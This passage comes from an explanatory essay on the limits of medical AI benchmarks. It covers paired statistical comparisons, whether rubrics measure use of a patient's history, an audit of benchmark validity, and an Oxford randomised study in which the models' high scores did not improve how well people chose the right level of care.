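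When two models answer the same questions, researchers should calculate the difference in score on each question and average them. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, and this shared difficulty cancels out. If each model's score has a standard error of 2 points and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing the scores this way reduces the margin of error for the difference from 5.5 points to 3.9. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this method to larger groups of models. Ranking ten models involves 45 comparisons, and about two would look significant by chance even if the models were equally good, so researchers also need to adjust for the number of comparisons. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests 11 models on patient triage, the intervals for many neighbouring models overlap, and the paper does not treat its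 detailed ranking as reliable.

### Agreement and validity

All of these corrections bring a score closer to the one physicians would have given. The usefulness of that score depends on its validity, meaning whether it measures what people think it measures. People who read a medical score usually want to know whether the model will help patients. A judge could agree with physicians on every criterion, and readers could still learn little about this from the score.

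An experiment with PrecepTron suggests that some rubrics do not measure how well a model uses a patient's information. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the beginning of each case. On four of five questions about managing a patient, it earned at least 80% of the rubric's points from the first 50 tokens, or about 40 words. On three of them, 10 tokens were enough. GPT-5 also saw the first 50 tokens of 50 diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are typically about 1,600 tokens long. Its list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one in 42% of cases, but its first choice was right in only 12%.

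The model had probably not memorised the cases, which were unpublished or appeared after its training. The management questions themselves often contained important details, and the rubrics may have given credit for sensible general advice. If a model scores almost as well without most of the patient's history, the score is a poor measure of how it handles that history. Five questions about three cases are too few to show that rubrics in general are flawed, but any benchmark developer could run the same test with little effort.

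Many developers publish little evidence that their benchmarks are valid. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, drew up MedCheck, a list of 46 criteria for medical benchmarks, and applied it to 56 of them:

| Finding | Benchmarks |
|---|---:|
| Has highly realistic scenarios | 21 (38%) |
| Gives a convincing analysis of whether it covers the skills it claims to test | 30 (54%) |
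| Considers only one quality, such as accuracy | 19 (34%) |
| Does not test how models handle uncertainty | 51 (91%) |
| Does not test whether small changes to the input alter the result | 50 (89%) |
| Does not address whether models have seen the questions | 49 (88%) |

A language model made the first assessment of each benchmark, and three researchers in language processing with experience of clinical informatics then revised it. They used only public documents, so a benchmark could lose marks for a check that its developers had made but not described. The audit also includes exam questions and image tests, so the percentages do not apply specifically to long answers. A benchmark could meet most of the criteria without predicting any benefit to patients. One criterion is whether scores correlate with clinical performance, and the paper cites a 2025 study by Alaa and colleagues that found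 this correlation was poor for existing benchmarks.

### When people use the models

The best evidence of a gap between models' scores and their performance in use comes from a randomised study led by the University of Oxford. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what kind of care each problem needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions might be causing it. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

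| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs.

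Information got lost at two points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. The models also offered an average of 2.2 conditions, of which about a third were right, and people were hardly better than the models at picking out the right ones. The models made errors too. When two people described a bleed in the brain in nearly the same words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

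The drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% in naming the illness probably overstates the harm, since a person can go to the right place without knowing what the illness is called. The gap in choosing the right level of care was at least 12 points. The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to act out a written scenario. People with real symptoms might describe them better, or might be too frightened to describe them well.

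Two common substitutes for human testing, exam questions and simulated patients, did not predict these results. On 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. Patients simulated by a language model did better than real people, and their success at naming conditions in each scenario was unrelated to that of the human users.

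The study collected its data between August and October 2024, and today's models are far more capable. A newer model might ask for the missing symptoms or give one clear recommendation, but only repeating the experiment with current models could show how much of the gap remains. Part of the problem seems to persist, because the models in *CARE-Bench*, which include GPT-5.5, often recommended non-urgent care instead of asking for more information when the patient had given too little.

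*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that benchmarks skip the work of finding the relevant facts, because someone has already chosen them and put them into the question. Doctors do much of that work by taking a history. In an older study that the paper cites, the diagnosis made after the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 of 80 new patients. The warfarin example has the same flaw, because every method so far has graded answers to a woman who mentions that she takes warfarin. A real patient might ask only whether ibuprofen is good for a sore knee, and the most important thing a chatbot could do then is ask what else she takes.

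### From scores to decisions and outcomes

Some studies connect long answers with clinical decisions. In the NOHARM trial, generalists wrote better plans with an AI model's help but left out many of its good recommendations. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. These results suggest that access to a better answer improves decisions by less than the model's own score would imply. But in all of these studies, graders scored decisions about written cases, so the results do not show what would have happened to a patient.

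A successful trial of one model can show that the model helps, but not that a higher-scoring model would help more, so it can't establish that scores predict benefit. The Oxford study compared three models. On its own, GPT-4o chose the right level of care 64.7% of the time, 16 points more than Llama 3. Neither GPT-4o's users nor Llama 3's did significantly better than the control group, so GPT-4o's higher score brought its users no clear advantage.

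A direct test would randomly assign patients on warfarin to several chatbots with clearly different rubric scores, then record which painkillers the patients took, how often their INR was too high and how many had a serious bleed. Serious bleeds are rare enough that the trial would need thousands of patients. But clinics already measure the INR, so a smaller trial could at least show whether more patients stay in the safe range when they use chatbots that score higher on the INR criterion.
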